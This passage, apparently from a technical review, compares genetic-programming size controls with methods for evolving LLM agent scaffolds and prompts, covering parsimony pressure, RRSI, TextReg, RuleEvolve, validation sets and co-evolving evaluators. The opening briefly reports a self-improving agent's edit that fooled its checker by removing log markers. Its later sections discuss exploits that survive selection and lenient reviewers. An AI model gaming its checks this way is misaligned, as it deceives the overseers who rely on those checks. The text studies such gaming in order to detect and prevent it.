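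Readable code also helps people find things that shouldn't be there, which takes less understanding than explaining why a program works. In the bijection study, one program got a nearly perfect score by searching for a path with the right property instead of constructing one. Brown and colleagues expect that any mathematician would reject the program at once. Anyone who read the edit that fooled the Darwin Gödel Machine's checker could see that it removed the log markers.

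## Remedies that limit size and complexity

Smaller programs take less compute to run and are usually easier to read, so limiting size is the obvious remedy for bloat. GP researchers also hoped it would reduce overfitting, but their results were mostly disappointing. Yet several methods from 2026 that limit the size or cost of prompts and scaffolds do better on new tasks than methods without such limits.

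### Size controls in genetic programming

The four programs that showed earlier how selection changes average size have 10, 20, 30 and 40 nodes and fitness 1, 1, 2 and 2. GP's main size controls treat them differently:

| Method | Rule | Effect on the four programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Reject any program above a fixed size or depth | A limit of 35 nodes removes the largest |
| Linear parsimony pressure | Select on fitness minus c times size | With c = 0.02, fitness becomes 0.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.2 |
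| Lexicographic parsimony | Prefer higher fitness, and the smaller program in a tie | 10 nodes beats 20, 30 beats 40, and 40 still beats 10 |
| Tarpeian method | Give a random share of the larger-than-average programs the worst possible fitness | The programs with 30 and 40 nodes are at risk |
| Operator equalisation | Set a quota for each range of sizes and turn away children whose range is full | If quotas follow average fitness, programs above 20 nodes get twice as many places as the rest |
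| Multi-objective selection | Keep every program unless another is at least as good in both fitness and size and better in one | The programs with 10 and 30 nodes survive |

A hard size limit is the simplest remedy, but it can backfire. Many systems put the parent back into the population when a child is too large. Poli and colleagues point out that parents just below the limit are the most likely to have oversized children, so the system keeps copying them and the population fills with programs of nearly the maximum size.

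The Tarpeian method saves computing time because the system never runs the programs it rejects. Randomly rejecting a larger share of the oversized programs strengthens the pressure against growth.

Operator equalisation grew out of the crossover bias theory, which attributes bloat to the many tiny programs that crossover produces. Silva, Vanneschi and Dignum (2011), in *Operator equalisation for bloat free genetic programming*, tested two versions. One rejects a child program if its size range is already full, unless the child is unusually good. The other mutates the child until it fits a range with room. They found that GP was essentially free of bloat with this method. The first version has to score a child before deciding whether to make an exception, so every rejection wastes an evaluation.

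Lexicographic parsimony, which prefers the smaller of two programs with equal scores, has no coefficient to set. *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) reports two experiments in which the method reduced tree size while keeping fitness good, particularly when combined with a depth limit. It has little effect when scores rarely tie, so some versions group similar scores into buckets and treat all scores in a bucket as equal.

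Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019) explain in their survey, *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, that multi-objective selection avoids having to decide how much fitness to trade for a smaller program. Its weakness is that a useless one-node program can survive indefinitely because no program is smaller. Panait and Luke proposed a version biased toward fitness in *Alternative Bloat Control Methods*.

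Some of these methods suit scaffold evolution poorly. A search that tests 60 scaffolds has too few to fill quotas for different sizes or to risk rejecting good candidates at random. Linear and lexicographic parsimony need only two candidates to compare. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's utility formula is already a form of linear parsimony, with cost and time in place of size.

### The coefficient that holds average size still

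In linear parsimony pressure, c is hard to choose. If it is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the search favors tiny programs that do nothing. *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) uses Price's theorem to calculate c.

The theorem gives the change in average size when programs get copies in proportion to fitness. With the penalty, selection acts on f − cℓ instead of f, where f is fitness and ℓ is size. The covariance of size with this adjusted fitness is

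$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,\,f-c\ell)=\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)-c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell),$$

since the covariance of size with itself is its variance. The expected change in average size is therefore

$$\Delta\bar{\ell}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)-c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{\bar f-c\,\bar\ell}.$$

This is zero when

$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The same ratio is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, so the penalty cancels the part of fitness that rises linearly with size. Selection then acts on the rest.

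In the four-program example, the covariance is 5. The sizes lie 15, 5, 5 and 15 nodes from their average of 25, so their variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) ÷ 4 = 125, and c = 5 ÷ 125 = 0.04. The adjusted fitness values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The programs therefore make up 30%, 10%, 40% and 20% of the next generation, and the average size is

$$0.3\times10+0.1\times20+0.4\times30+0.2\times40=25.$$

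Without the penalty, average program size would have risen to 28.3 nodes. The penalty also slows progress, with average fitness rising from 1.5 to 1.6 instead of 1.67. It gives the ten-node program more offspring than the 40-node program, even though the larger program is twice as fit.

Small errors in c have large effects. With c = 0.01, the average size rises to 28, and with c = 0.05 it falls to 20. Because covariance and variance change during a run, Poli and McPhee recalculate c in every generation. In their experiments this controlled average size tightly, even when the target rose and fell during the run. HeuristicLab, a software package for evolutionary search, includes a slightly more general version that penalizes size raised to a power k. Its coefficient is Cov(ℓ, f) ÷ Cov(ℓ, ℓᵏ), which is the formula above when k is 1.

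The formula assumes that variation adds as much as it removes, which is true on average of ordinary crossover but not of most language models. Suppose every edit adds d nodes and leaves fitness unchanged. Average size then stays constant only if selection removes d nodes per round, which requires

$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)+d\,\bar f}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)+d\,\bar\ell}.$$

With d = 5, this gives 12.5 ÷ 250 = 0.05. The adjusted fitness values become 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, so one of the two best programs leaves no offspring, and average fitness stays at 1.5. In this small example, holding size constant against a proposer that always adds cancels the entire gain from selection. Changing the edits themselves, by asking or training the proposer to delete, would sacrifice less of that gain.

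### When size pressure harms the search

Lexicographic parsimony, which breaks ties in fitness by choosing the smaller program, can completely block improvements that begin with a step that adds length but brings no gain. Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* for a search that adds, deletes or replaces one leaf at a time and keeps any result that is no worse under this rule.

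In one test problem, each leaf is a vote for or against one of many variables, and a variable earns a point only if the votes for it outnumber those against by a set margin. Suppose the margin is two and a variable has no votes yet. The first vote in favor makes the tree larger without raising the score, so under the size rule the search discards the new tree and never reaches the second vote. In experiments without the size rule, the same search solved the problem.

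The same size rule lets the search finish efficiently on another problem, where a variable needs two-thirds of its votes in favor and larger majorities earn small extra bonuses. Without the rule, the tree fills up with redundant votes and the search can't finish in a reasonable time.

These problems are artificial, but the same difficulty can arise in a scaffold. A tool that saves notes is useless until a second edit makes the agent read them. A search that makes one edit at a time and penalizes length would reject either edit on its own. Kötzing and colleagues found that joining two whole trees and then trimming the result solved all their test problems. The nearest equivalent in a scaffold search is to let a candidate contain several edits at once.

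Eliminating bloat also does not necessarily eliminate overfitting. In *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010) noted that this seems to contradict the widely held principle that the best model is the one with the shortest description. They proposed separate measures for bloat, overfitting and how complicated a program's behavior is.

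Sambo (2021) compared a method that favors fast-running programs against ordinary genetic programming (GP) and GP with bloat control, and concluded that the results "question the overall benefits of bloat control". In a doctoral thesis, Sambo (2022) argued that program size isn't a consistent measure of complexity because it depends on how a solution is written.

Size pressure did help when researchers applied it selectively. The method in *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) checks whether scores on training data and on separate validation data still rise and fall together. When they stop, it shrinks the programs with the covariance method. Otherwise, it lets them grow. This reduced overfitting on two real datasets.

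### Several limits on one scaffold search

*RRSI* (Xia, Han et al., 2026) combines several limits in one system for evolving scaffolds. The name stands for regularized recursive self-improvement. In statistics, regularization means restraining a model so that it fits its data less closely. The system keeps one current scaffold and normally drafts two candidates per round to replace it. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 was the executor, proposer and critic. The proposer may edit any part of the scaffold, but RRSI restricts how much it changes at once and which changes survive.

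The first restriction is a shrinking edit budget. In round t of T, a candidate may contain at most

$$b_t=b_{\min}+(b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

separate edits, rounded to a whole number. For coding tasks, this falls from four edits to one over 20 rounds. A bundle of edits can fit more quirks of the search set, and useless edits can hitchhike with a helpful one. With a single edit per candidate, the score shows what that edit did.

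The proposer also gets a record of earlier edits, with the reason for each one and its effect on score and cost. If three rounds pass without an improvement larger than the noise, RRSI reserves one of the two candidates for changing a part of the scaffold that the search hasn't tried changing.

A critic then reads each change before it is scored and rejects any that contains names, values or answers from the search tasks, or that adds components that have no effect. Screening before scoring prevents a candidate with leaked task details from getting an inflated score and being built on in later rounds.

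The noise floor applies to the remaining candidates. Before the search, Xia and colleagues score the unchanged scaffold several times to measure how much its results vary by chance, and call this δ. For coding, with 89 tasks attempted twice each, δ is three passes out of 178. A candidate must score at least S* − δ, where S* is the best score so far. Without this floor, small losses that each look like noise could add up to a large one.

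Added cost must also be earned. If a candidate's score rises by ΔS, and ΔS is larger than δ, the relative increase in tokens, ΔC, may be at most

$$\Delta C\le\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S.$$

For coding, this allows 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each additional pass. One early candidate used 130% more tokens but was eligible because it gained seven passes, which raised its limit to 185%. If it had gained only four, the limit would have been 110% and it would have been ineligible.

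The coding version does not count a gain that is within the noise. A candidate with such a gain must save tokens or introduce a kind of component, such as a memory or a sub-agent, that no accepted edit has used before. Xia and colleagues report that the search rejected a candidate that gained three passes but used 26% more tokens.

Finally, when no edit to a kind of component has raised the score in the last four or five rounds, RRSI prompts the proposer to prune what that component has accumulated. This rule can target something useful, because an edit that helped in round 2 has no recent gain by round 10. The floor blocks any deletion that lowers the score by more than δ, but it lets smaller losses through.

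Xia and colleagues relate their rules to regularization in statistics, but most of them also have a counterpart in GP:

| Part of RRSI | Closest GP method | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edit budget | Hard limit | It caps the number of edits, and one edit can be any length |
| Critic | None | Nothing in a GP loop reads what a piece of code is for |
| Noise floor | Soule's relaxed rule, which keeps children that score no worse than their parents | It accepts small losses, and it concerns score, not size |
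| Cost rule for clear gains | Linear parsimony pressure | It charges for tokens used at work, and it only excludes candidates; the score picks the winner |
| Cost rule within the noise | Lexicographic parsimony with buckets | A new kind of component can pass despite a higher cost |
| Pruning | Automatic simplification | The proposer chooses what to delete, guided by each component's recent record |

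The cost rule's penalty rate also stays fixed during a run, whereas Poli and McPhee recalculate theirs. After a 10% allowance, the coding version subtracts about 2.25 points of score for each 100% of extra tokens. This slows growth but doesn't stop it. The credit for new components and the larger edit budget in early rounds may each help with the trap that Kötzing and colleagues found.

### Lower search scores, better transfer

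Xia and colleagues ran their main comparison on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work that asks an agent to read documents and write new ones. The search used 120 tasks and held out another 40. They then ran the finished scaffolds on three benchmarks of other professional work, with different tasks, tools and grading. They repeated the search with parts of RRSI switched off:

| Version | Search set | Held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks (average) | Tokens per attempt |
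|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Unregularized evolution | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Proposal rules only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Selection rules only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The version with the best search score was the worst evolved scaffold on the other benchmarks and the most expensive to run. The versions scored nearly the same on the held-out legal tasks, which fits the earlier point that a pattern shared across a benchmark also raises scores on its held-out tasks.

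Compared with unregularized evolution, the selection rules alone added 1.6 points on the other benchmarks, and the proposal rules alone added 0.7. Together they added 3.3, so each group helped more when the other was present. The Shapley value, which averages each group's contribution over both orders of adding them, is 2.1 points for the selection rules and 1.2 for the proposal rules. The selection rules also produced most of the token savings.

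A second full run averaged 43.7 on the other benchmarks, against 43.6 for the first, so the main result seems stable. Xia and colleagues give only one result for each partial version, so the split between the groups is less certain. They also didn't give the starting scaffold as much computation as RRSI, which used 55% more tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the 3.9-point gain, but it can't explain RRSI's lead over unregularized evolution, which used even more.

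The finished scaffolds differ in content as well as length. On the same tasks, Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that restated how the benchmark graded its documents. It had the highest search score of any method, 93.0, but gained only 0.9 points on the other benchmarks. Another method, TTHE, accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, including about 1,000 that applied only to documents with marked-up changes. Its final scaffold scored 1.7 points below its starting point on the other benchmarks.

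RRSI accepted only four edits from 32 scored candidates. One makes the agent recheck its coverage before finishing. The other three add checks that read the finished file and report specific gaps, such as a figure from the source documents that is missing from it. Such checks can help with almost any written work.

The gains in coding were smaller but still positive. A search on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the score on that benchmark by 6.0 points and the score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.8, from 82.0 to 83.8. In engineering design, a search raised the score by 4.9 points on the benchmark it was run on and by 4.3 on another. Simulators graded the designs, so the improvement can't come from writing in a style that a judging model prefers.

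### Prompts without rules for single cases

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, deal with evolved prompts that grow longer and fill up with narrow rules. Their example of a narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables when the input mentions them. A broad rule for the same counting task would be to list every item before giving the total. They express the waste in a prompt p as

$$I(p)=|p|\times\big(1-\bar s(p)\big),$$

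where |p| is its length in tokens and s̄ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A long prompt of broad rules can score well on this measure, and so can a short prompt with a few narrow ones.

TextReg doesn't calculate this number. It approximates the idea with a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, in three steps:

1. It sorts each suggested correction into general rules, patches for single cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. A growing list records which rules have come up before, and repeated ones get more weight.
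2. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or its rules have become narrower. If so, it writes an instruction to shorten or generalize them.
3. The next rewrite follows both the correction and this instruction, with the correction taking priority.

Fu and colleagues evolved prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on harder versions with five and seven. On the seven-object puzzles, averaged over two small models, the results were these:

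| Prompt | Final length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 41 | 42.0% |
| TextGrad, which rewrites prompts from written feedback | 351 | 39.8% |
| REVOLVE, which also tracks how answers change | 131 | 43.9% |
| TextReg | 160 | 47.0% |

TextGrad's prompt grew more than eightfold and did worse than the original on the harder puzzles. REVOLVE's was the shortest of the evolved prompts but did worse than TextReg's, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

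Two further comparisons help separate the causes of TextReg's advantage over TextGrad. Averaged over four test models and both harder versions of two puzzles, TextGrad scored 53.3% and TextReg 60.2%. Adding a plain length penalty to TextGrad, a direct form of linear parsimony pressure, raised its score to 55.5%, which closed about a third of the gap. Letting TextGrad choose the best of eight rewrites at each step, with about as many model calls as TextReg uses, raised its score to 57.9% and closed about two-thirds. These two gains may overlap, but extra calls alone still left TextGrad about 2.3 points behind TextReg.

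TextReg's generality came with a lower score on the original puzzles, about two points below TextGrad's. The models were also small and fairly old. TextReg still led with a larger model, but every method scored close to perfect on some of the puzzles.

### Rules that make an agent write less

Size pressure can also apply to what an agent produces. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, present RuleEvolve, which evolves instruction files such as AGENTS.md. A language model writes variants of the rules. The system then has an agent solve tasks under each variant and scores the rules by

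$$S=-(\text{characters of code})-3000\times(\text{fall in pass rate}).$$

The second term is zero unless the agent solves fewer tasks than it does without any rules. The score applies linear parsimony to the code but doesn't limit the length of the rules. Losing one percentage point of pass rate counts only as much as adding 30 characters of code, so a rule that saved 400 characters per solution and broke a tenth of the solutions would still improve the score.

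In ten repeats with GPT-4.1 mini on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the evolved rules shortened the average solution from 1,028 to 794 characters and left the pass rate unchanged at 50.2%. With a stronger model, GPT-5.3 Codex, solutions shrank from 1,410 to 453 characters, and the pass rate rose slightly. But shorter code sometimes took longer to produce. On 100 tasks in real repositories, the average time per solution rose from 131 to 297 seconds.

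Much of the reduction in size came from removing text that helps people. The share of code with docstrings fell from 47% to 1%, and the remaining lines became denser. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the rules removed documentation and defensive checks rather than redundant logic. This is a problem for scaffolds that edit themselves, because the score penalizes explanations that people need to review the code.

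The evolved rules were also bloated. Jiang and colleagues grouped one file's 16 sections into six categories and removed each category in turn. Removing the four sections about process and budgets made the generated code slightly shorter, so those sections did not improve the score. The score counted only the length of the generated code, so longer rules carried no penalty. The effects of removing each category add up to 325 characters, but the whole file saved 587, which suggests that some sections overlap in what they do.

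### Prompt length and the number of examples

There is also a mathematical reason to worry about long prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are about V^L prompts of length L, so a longer prompt gives a search more ways to fit its examples by accident. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, turn this into a bound. For N examples drawn at random, the gap between the success rate on those examples and the true rate is, with probability 1 − η, at most

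$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(V+1)}+\sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\eta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

for every prompt of up to L tokens. To keep the gap fixed, the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt. Yu and colleagues also show that no bound of this generality can do much better, because for some models and tasks a long enough prompt can fit all the examples and fail almost everywhere else.

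The bound is far too conservative for practical use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and η = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points takes about 1.5 million examples for a 160-token prompt and 3.3 million for a 351-token one. Prompt searches use dozens or hundreds of examples, and the prompts they find often generalize anyway. The bound also holds only if new tasks come from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't cover transfer to another benchmark.

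One reason for the caution is that the bound treats every string of tokens, including gibberish, as equally plausible. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) replaces length with the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, given a short description of the task. The resulting bound penalizes unusual details much more than natural wording.

They tested this on hate-speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A search for accuracy alone found a long prompt that listed religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. Its error was 8.7% on the search examples and 14.1% on test data. A search that also favored probable prompts chose "Is this hate speech?" Its error was higher on the search examples (13.1%) but lower on test data (11.2%). The guaranteed upper limit on its error was 47%, which is loose but at least below 100%. This is one small classification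 task, but Xia and colleagues found the same pattern of a worse search score and a better result on new cases.

### Why shorter seems better here

Removing inviable code from a GP tree can't reduce overfitting, because that code never affected the program's output. Nordin and Banzhaf argued that evolution already favors short, general solutions. They argued that researchers can see this only when they exclude inviable code from the size measurement, since it makes up most of the total.

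A prompt has no inviable text, and much of what a search adds to it comes directly from failures on the search set. Deleting a rule about tomatoes, for example, both shortens the prompt and removes some overfitting. Size and overfitting are therefore more closely linked in prompts than in program trees, though still loosely. Meta-Harness's 730 words, far fewer than TTHE's 8,500, still fitted the grading scheme of one benchmark.

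Most of the improvement in transfer seems to come from rules about an edit's content and the quality of the evidence for it. TextReg beat both a plain length penalty and a shorter prompt. HarnessCompass, which banned task-specific edits, improved transfer without rewarding brevity. RuleEvolve put strong pressure on length alone and produced shorter code with about the same pass rate.

There is less evidence on RRSI's individual parts. In its coding run, the critic rejected only one of 38 candidates, for a mislabeled edit rather than a leaked task detail. The proposer may have avoided such details, or the critic may have missed them. Because the critic directly removed so little in that run, the noise floor, the cost rule, the edit budget and the record of past edits are likelier causes, but Xia and colleagues switched parts off only in groups. Running RRSI without the cost rule but with everything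 else in place would show whether the rule improves transfer or only saves tokens.

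## Remedies that change how candidates are tested

Besides limiting program size, GP researchers have changed the tests to make it harder to score well without solving the task. Most of their methods have a counterpart in scaffold evolution, where conditions are more difficult because scores are noisy and the proposer can often read the tests.

### A separate set for the final choice

A search can pick its winner using cases that were not used to evolve the candidates. Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, tried this on six classification problems, such as telling malignant breast tumors from benign ones. They scored programs on two-thirds of the training data and kept the remaining third as a validation set. In each generation, they validated only the programs with the best trade-offs between error and size. They selected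 the program with the lowest validation error in the whole run and measured its performance on a separate test set.

Using a validation set made the winning programs smaller but no more accurate. On the tumor data, the average test error was 3.4% without the validation set and 3.3% with it, while the average program shrank from 83 nodes to 34. On a credit-approval problem, the error went from 29.3% to 29.5% and the size from 175 nodes to 78. A validation set also leaves less data for the search, which may explain why accuracy didn't improve.

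On the credit problem, the winners still had a lower average error on the validation set (27.3%) than on the test set (29.5%). Gagné and colleagues suspected that they had checked so many programs against the validation set that some fitted it by chance.

GEPA, the prompt-evolving system described earlier, also splits its training tasks. The proposer sees traces only from a feedback set, and a second set is used to select prompts. But Agrawal and colleagues use that second set to choose parents throughout the run and then to choose the final winner. In the deep-research study, which used GEPA, the gain on the tasks used to choose the winner was more than twice the gain on new tasks.

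### New cases every round

Another approach is to test programs on a new random subset of cases in each generation. Suppose a GP system has 200 cases and uses 20 at a time. A program that has memorized one case benefits from it in only one generation out of ten, on average. Scoring each program also takes a tenth of the compute, so the system can run more generations with the same total compute.

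Scores on 20 cases are noisier than scores on 200, but a program of average ability has only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the top half five times in a row by luck. This protection works only if the system scores survivors again in every generation. Many scaffold searches store each candidate's first score in an archive, so a candidate keeps a lucky score. GP systems often combine the method with lexicase selection, described below. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) cites "Random subsampling improves performance in lexicase selection," a paper whose title gives its finding.

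GEPA does something similar when it first screens a new prompt. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), GEPA shuffles the feedback tasks, works through them in small batches, and compares parent and child on the same batch. This prevents a child from winning just because its batch was easier. But the set of tasks used to pick parents and the winner stays fixed.

The number of cases matters at least as much as how often they change. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, evolved a scaffold for an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. They ran four 30-round searches that differed only in the number of attempts per round. Each search kept its cases fixed, and a new scaffold replaced the old one only if it solved more of them. The starting scaffold succeeded in 51% of attempts at held-out tasks.

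| Attempts per round | Success on the search set, start to finish | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 67% |

The search with ten attempts made the largest gain on its own cases and almost none on new tasks. Wei and colleagues ran only one search of each size, so the exact figures could easily differ in a repeat. They also tested four other scaffolds from each search, and the averages rose steadily with batch size, from 44.6% to 61.0%. The variety of cases may matter as much as their number, because a search with five cases can cover at most five of the ten training tasks. The largest search needed about 3,100 attempts, each of which could take up to half an hour.

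### One scaffold for five benchmarks

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested scaffolds on tasks that were both new and varied. Each round used 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering command-line work, simulated phone apps, office documents, bank customer service and software repair. No task appeared twice in the first five rounds. The same model did the tasks and then edited the scaffold, which started as a single 49-line file.

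Memorizing a task is useless under these conditions, and an edit that helps one benchmark at the expense of four others should look bad in the next batch. Average success on held-out tasks changed as follows:

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, average of three runs | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
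| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The two stronger models matched scaffolds that professional engineers had written for them. Sol's scaffold also gained an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks that were not used to evolve it. Nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the starting scaffold crashed whenever a search printed too much text. The evolved scaffold shortened the output, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

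Luna's loss shows that fresh tasks alone can't stop a scaffold from getting worse. Its scaffold deleted old messages when a conversation grew long, sometimes including the user's requests. The agent then searched for information it no longer had, and its runs got longer. Luna treated the long runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. Xu's system never compared the new scaffold's score with the old one's, so nothing stopped the decline. Wei and colleagues saw a similar decline when they accepted every edit: success on the training cases fell from 42% to 34% within ten rounds.

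Testing on a variety of tasks protects performance only on the kinds of task included. In a later stage, Xu evolved Sol's scaffold on a new benchmark and mixed in some old tasks as a safeguard. The last edit added a rule that made one category of the phone-app tasks impossible, and none of the old tasks in that batch came from that category. The score on the phone-app benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. Xu didn't run the same search on a single benchmark, so the effect of mixing is unknown.

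### Lexicase selection

Most GP systems add up a program's errors and select on the total. Lexicase selection never computes a total. To choose one parent, it works like this:

1. Put every program in a pool and shuffle the cases.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first case.
3. If several are left, filter them by the next case, and so on.
4. If the cases run out, pick one of the remaining programs at random.

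Here are three programs with their errors on four cases:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A tournament among all three always picks A. Lexicase selection never does, because A isn't the best on any case. If case 2 comes first, B wins at once, and if case 3 or 4 comes first, C wins. If case 1 comes first, A drops out and the next case decides between B and C. B's chance is therefore

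$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14\times\tfrac13=\tfrac13,$$

and C's is two-thirds. B has by far the worst total, yet it may contain the only code that handles case 2.

Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, tested whether such specialists matter. They evolved programs for eight exercises based on introductory programming textbooks and counted a run as successful only if its program also passed a larger set of unseen tests. When they removed the programs with the worst totals before each selection, lexicase selection solved fewer problems and the population became less diverse. Removing these programs can remove the ancestors of a correct one. In an earlier run, 45 correct programs appeared in one generation, all children of the same parent, whose own parent had nearly the worst total in its generation.

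*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase selection has outperformed tournament selection on two standard sets of programming problems. The advantage is open to dispute, and *Automating Parent Selection Configuration* cites a critique titled "Was tournament selection all we ever needed?" The evidence concerns finding solutions. Lexicase selection reuses the same test cases, so it offers no special protection against overfitting to them.

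### How GEPA's rule differs

GEPA also keeps specialists. It finds the candidates with the best score on each task, drops any that another candidate dominates, and picks a parent from the rest with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best or tied for best. In the table above, GEPA would never pick A either. B is best on two cases and C on three, so GEPA would pick B with 40% probability and C with 60%, close to lexicase selection's 33% and 67%.

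GEPA and lexicase selection choose differently when ties are common, as they are with pass/fail tasks. Suppose two scaffolds, P and Q, both solve 80 of 100 tasks and both fail another ten. Of the remaining ten, P alone solves nine and Q alone solves one. GEPA counts every tie in favor of both, so P gets 99 points and Q gets 91, and GEPA chooses P only 52% of the time. Lexicase selection moves past ties, so the first task it reaches that only one scaffold solves decides the choice, and it chooses P 90% of the time.

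GEPA's weaker preference may suit noisy scores better. If 30 equally good scaffolds each have a 5% chance of solving a hard task, there is a 79% chance that at least one will, and a scaffold that solves it by luck looks like a specialist. In GP, epsilon lexicase keeps every program within a set tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of one in the table above, A survives every case and always wins, so the result depends heavily on the tolerance chosen.

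Before GEPA applies the per-task rule, it filters prompts for improvement in a validation step, as *Beneath the Surface* (2026) points out. That step compares batch averages, so a prompt that fixes one task and breaks two others in the batch never enters the pool. Rewarding the best result on each task could also help an exploit survive, because a trick that works on one task barely raises an average but can make a scaffold the best on that task for the rest of the run.

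### Tests that evolve

A fixed set of tests loses its value as programs learn to pass it. In 1990, Hillis tried evolving the tests along with the programs, which were sorting networks, or fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) notes that the smallest network for four numbers has five such steps. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts any list of numbers, so a four-input network can be fully checked with 16 tests, but a 16-input network needs 65,536.

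According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), Hillis's first networks got stuck on mediocre solutions and overfitted. Hillis then evolved the test lists too, as "parasites". A network earned credit for each list it sorted, and a set of lists earned credit each time it made a network fail, so lists that exposed faults multiplied while those every network could sort died out.

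The results depend on which programs face which tests. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (2024) compared ways of matching programs with tests, using sorting networks. When programs and tests were grouped at random, evolution quickly found working networks by adding extra swaps, but then struggled to remove them without breaking the networks. A small random sample of tests often misses the input that a network no longer sorts correctly after a swap is removed.

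The right answer to any new sorting test is easy to compute, which isn't true of most agent tasks. If a language model were rewarded for writing tasks that scaffolds fail, it could write tasks that are impossible or have the wrong answer attached. A scaffold search that evolves its tests therefore needs a fixed standard for judging them.

### Evaluators that evolve

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) evolves the evaluators along with the agents. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents by how well their descendants do. Each candidate is a codebase shared by agents that do a task, such as writing code, and agents that judge the results, for example by reviewing code. The scoring code and the code that runs the search can't be edited.

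The search runs in stages, and a single frozen reviewer grades everything within a stage. During that stage, the system also tests possible replacements on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that developers accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a replacement takes over only if it scores higher on the anchor than the current reviewer. After a replacement, the system deletes every record that depended on the old reviewer, so scores from two reviewers never mix.

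If each reviewer's measured score is within η of its true score Q on the anchor, a replacement can be worse than the old reviewer by at most twice that error:

$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ge Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta.$$

This prevents an evaluator from being promoted for grading agents leniently. It doesn't guarantee good judgment on work unlike anything in the anchor.

On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the evolved agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from the same kind of search with fixed evaluators. Both searches had real tests for the code, and the evolving reviewer gave a second opinion. The published percentages fit 112 graded attempts, which would make the lead eight attempts. If the attempts were independent, that difference would be about 1.3 standard deviations, so it may be partly luck. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the evolved agent led by 1.8 points,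 and its search cost less.

There is no test of correctness for writing scientific papers. The share of papers accepted by a panel of language-model reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the panel could have the same blind spots as the reviewers that guided the search. Iacob and colleagues corrected one such blind spot, which was that their reviewers were too lenient with machine-written papers. They collected papers that a reviewer had accepted before being replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and machine work. This method is close to Hillis's parasites, because the search supplies the examples that fooled earlier reviewers.

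### Why a reused validation set stops being independent

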